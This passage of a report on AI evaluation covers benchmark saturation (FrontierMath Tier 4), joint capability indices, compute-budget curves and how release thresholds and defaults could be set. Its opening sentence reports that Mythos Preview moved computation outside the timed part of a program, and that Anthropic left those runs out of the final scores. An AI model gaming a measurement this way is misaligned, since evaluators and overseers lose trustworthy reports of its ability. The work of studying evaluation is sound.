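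Someone has to check the winning runs, however. Mythos Preview found a way to move the computation outside the timed part of the program, and Anthropic left such runs out of the final scores.

### Adding harder items: FrontierMath Tier 4

Adding harder items lets a test rank systems again, but possibly not for long. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of original problems by expert mathematicians. The hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, and Epoch AI kept 48 of them private for scoring.

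Wolf (2025) reported a best early score of 6.3% in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. Later scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. 量子位 (2026), in the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, said that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated.

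| Model | Problems solved | Score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, July 2025 | 3 of 48 | 6.3% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 6 of 48 | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 of 48 | 38% | Original |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 40 of 41 | 97.6% | Revised June 2026 |

Tier 4 could rank the leaders for only part of those 14 months. At first its problems were too hard. Solving three did not distinguish o4-mini from a model that solved none, because McNemar's test requires at least six disagreements in one direction to show a difference. By September 2026 the problems were too easy, since a rival would have to score about 83% or less to be distinguishable from GPT-6 Astra on 41 problems.

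The rise from 6.3% to 97.6% also reflects both better models and a better test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected problems and seven removed ones. If no model could get credit for any of those 19, the highest possible score on the original test was about 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved about 60% of the sound problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that models were increasingly running out of *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so Epoch AI gave them ten times as many in November 2025.

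OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original private problems, so leaks could have inflated its models' scores. But Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the 20 problems OpenAI had not seen and 25% of the 28 it could see, so access does not explain the model's score.

Few people expected FrontierMath Tier 4 to saturate so quickly. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of the year.

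The obvious successor was at first too hard to rank models. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 open problems chosen from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check the proof, so there is no answer key that could contain errors. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and four other models solved none, which is too few successes to rank the five.

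Such a test can also lose hard items before it becomes useful. Epoch AI notes that in October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, including solutions to many of the 68 problems. Models trained later may have seen these solutions.

A test maker should therefore spread new items over a range of difficulty, including some that current models solve about half the time. Akhtar and colleagues also recommend rotating hidden items, reporting results by type of item, and deciding in advance when to revise, expand or retire the test. Deciding in advance is especially useful for a release test, because the test maker sets the rules before anyone knows which models would benefit.

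### Joining many tests on one scale

A developer can also combine old and new tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models and benchmarks on one scale, even where two models never took the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which applies the curve from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Each benchmark therefore has its own difficulty and steepness, and the method finds the values that best fit all the known scores. If one model took tests 1 and 2 and another took tests 2 and 3, test 2 connects them. The paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs.

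Such a scale can recover long-term trends that no single benchmark covers. It can also compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model when the first would score near zero on the hard tests and the second near 100% on the easy ones. It cannot recover a difference that none of its component tests detected.

Unsaturated tests have much more influence than saturated ones on a model's estimated capability. The fitting method minimises squared errors in the scores, so a benchmark's influence depends on the square of the curve's slope, which is greatest at a score of 50%. One benchmark on which the model scores 50% has about as much influence as 74 equally steep ones on which it scores 97%. If an index had 41 benchmarks, the number Epoch AI gives for its own, and a model scored 97% on 38 and 50% on three, those three would have about 85% of the total influence on its estimate.

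Anthropic had this problem with its own version of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, which made the model's score less certain. Anthropic also found that its models' recent growth rate was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where it divided the two periods.

Ho and colleagues tested a similar method of their own on simulated data with steady progress, and it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it only to flag cases for further investigation.

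The hardest benchmarks have the opposite weakness. Few models score well on them, so most of the data comes from the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of these tests. To guard against noise at both ends, Epoch AI says it gives a model a score for a single field, such as mathematics, only if the model has results between 5% and 95% on at least two of that field's benchmarks. Anyone who publishes a joint scale could usefully report how many benchmarks each model has with results in that range.

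The model with the higher overall score can also be the weaker one on a particular skill. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164, so a software company that chose by the overall index would pick the model with the lower software score.

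Even the overall order may be uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for three leading models from late 2024 and early 2025 were about 3 to 5 points wide, and neighbouring intervals overlapped. If the 2026 intervals are similar, a two-point lead is weak evidence that the leading model is better.

Converting the index into hours doesn't solve the problem for a release decision. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicted METR's time horizons well, with an R² of 0.85. But in their formula, overestimating capability by 0.2 units doubles the predicted horizon, and their ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another.

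### Reporting a curve over computing budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends replacing the single score with a curve that shows how performance changes as a model gets more computing power. An evaluator who limits the number of tokens may mistake an unfinished attempt for a lack of ability. AISI found that, until recently, extra tokens rarely changed results, but newer models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

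AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity suite only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. An evaluator applying an eight-hour threshold would reach opposite conclusions at the two budgets.

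If the curve is still rising when the evaluator stops, the last score is only a lower bound. A flat curve well below 100% is better evidence that the model has reached its limit in that setup. AISI saw this on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. It suspects extra compute helps less when a model cannot check its own work.

Curves can also separate models whose final scores tie. If two models solve nearly every task with 50 million tokens, the evaluator can compare them at 5 million. This shows which model is more efficient, which matters to a buyer who pays for tokens. The comparison is less useful for judging what a well-funded attacker could achieve, and it cannot measure abilities beyond the hardest task in the suite.

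The main drawback is that a budget 20 times larger can cost up to 20 times as much. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones and to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which more tokens don't help a model reach harder tasks. Until that works, a developer could test every model at a modest budget and reserve the largest budgets for models near a release threshold.

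### Judging each system on its own

The easiest option is to stop ranking and check only whether each system is acceptable. This is often enough for a buyer with a clear requirement, or for a developer whose policy sets a maximum failure rate.

But a developer who makes this choice must also give up conclusions that depend on a ranking. In May 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview, and that catastrophic risk remained low with its existing safeguards. The first conclusion ranks two models, which similar scores on saturated tests cannot support, so the developer needs tests that would detect an increase large enough to matter.

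### The parts of a release rule

Before a developer sees any test results, it should write down how each test will affect the release. It should write the *claim* first, because the claim determines what the test has to measure. A good model is AISI's full statement of one result, which gives the token budget, the success rate, how long the tasks take humans and the kind of task to which the result applies.

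The table shows a complete rule with an invented threshold of 40 hours. It assumes a suite like METR's former one, which was unreliable above 16 hours.

| Part of the rule | Wording in the example |
|---|---|
| Claim | With safeguards off and up to 100 million tokens per task, the model completes fewer than half of software tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours |
| Pass mark | A 50% time horizon below 40 hours |
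| Confidence required | The whole 95% interval is below the pass mark |
| Upper limit of the test | 16 hours |
| Off the scale | The interval extends above 16 hours, the result depends on how graders treat disputed runs, or success is still rising at the largest budget |
| Default action | Apply the stronger safeguards and admit only vetted users until new evidence clears the model |

The token budget has to suit the threshold. AISI found that the number of tokens needed for a task grows in proportion to the time a human takes, raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1. A 40-hour task would therefore take roughly 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, which already takes millions. On AISI's 20-hour simulated network attack, no model succeeded with a budget under 30 million tokens.

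### Applying the 40-hour rule

| 95% interval for the time horizon | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 10 hours | Clears the threshold | Release with ordinary safeguards |
| 6 to 30 hours | Off the scale, although the interval is below 40 hours | Default |
| 8.5 to 55 hours | Neither clears nor breaches the threshold | Default |
| 45 to 90 hours | Off the scale, although the interval is above 40 hours | Default |

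An interval of 3 to 10 hours is entirely below the 40-hour threshold and within the range the suite can measure. The interval METR reported for Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, contains the threshold. The model might be able to do 40-hour tasks or might be far from it, so the result is inconclusive and the release rule's default applies.

Above 16 hours, the figure depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, so the second row does not let the model pass even though the upper end of the interval is ten hours below the threshold. A developer willing to rely on that curve could let the model pass, but should say so in the rule in advance.

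This suite can show that a model is below the 40-hour threshold, but it cannot reliably show that a model has breached it. Claude Opus 4.5 would pass because its interval ended at about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 would not, because its interval reached 66 hours, although its estimate was 12. The rule can therefore restrict models whose estimated horizons are far below 40 hours.

To avoid that, the developer has to test near the threshold. Suppose it commissions 20 independent tasks of about 40 hours each. If the model's true success rate were 50%, it would solve five or fewer only about 2% of the time, so that result would support the claim. A model with a true rate of 20% would pass this test about 80% of the time, but one with a true rate of 30% only about 42% of the time.

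At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one successful human attempt at each task would cost $40,000 in total. Writing the tasks and paying for failed attempts would add to that. The developer would also have to wait for people to finish a week's work on every task, which is a reason to commission the tasks before the existing suite saturates.

### Strict defaults and discretion

Under a strict default, the stronger safeguards apply automatically whenever a result falls outside the range the test can measure. This protects the decision from commercial pressure, which is likely to be greatest when a developer has just built its best model. It also gives the developer a good reason to pay for harder tests, since delaying a leading model's release would probably cost far more than 20 new tasks.

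The default restricts many harmless models. Leading models have passed the 16-hour limit, so a developer still using that suite would have to apply the default to every new leading model. Users would lose access to useful systems, and competitors without such a rule would gain.

Discretion lets a developer use other evidence, such as a model's failures in everyday work, but outsiders can't check the result. Anthropic relied mainly on one company officer's qualitative judgement when it decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automated research. It admitted that the basis for this judgement was hard to make clear to others.

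Discretion also tempts developers to keep easy capability tests, because they can put off building better ones if saturation has no automatic consequences. Easy refusal tests are tempting under any rule because they make every model look safe. On a rule-out test, a strict default instead tempts developers to choose tasks so hard that even a dangerous model fails them. An outside reviewer should therefore approve the tasks as well as the results.

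Where the possible harm is severe, the best compromise is probably a strict default with a narrow exception. A named person could override the default by publishing the evidence, having an outside reviewer examine it, and setting an expiry date for the exception. The evidence should include specific failures on realistic tasks. For an ordinary product whose failures are minor and reversible, discretion is usually enough.

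### Official requirements

Regulators could require developers to state the limits of their tests. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, has a related provision on uncertainty. Signatories whose models may pose systemic risks are expected to include a safety margin in their criteria for accepting a risk, and the margin has to allow for weaknesses in the assessment, such as a failure to draw out a model's full ability. A developer can't choose a sensible margin without knowing where its tests stop measuring.

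*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking leading models. The need was clear, since a co-founder of the security firm Armadin said its agents had beaten every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks. But a classified process could let officials know each test's limits while buyers and outside researchers do not.
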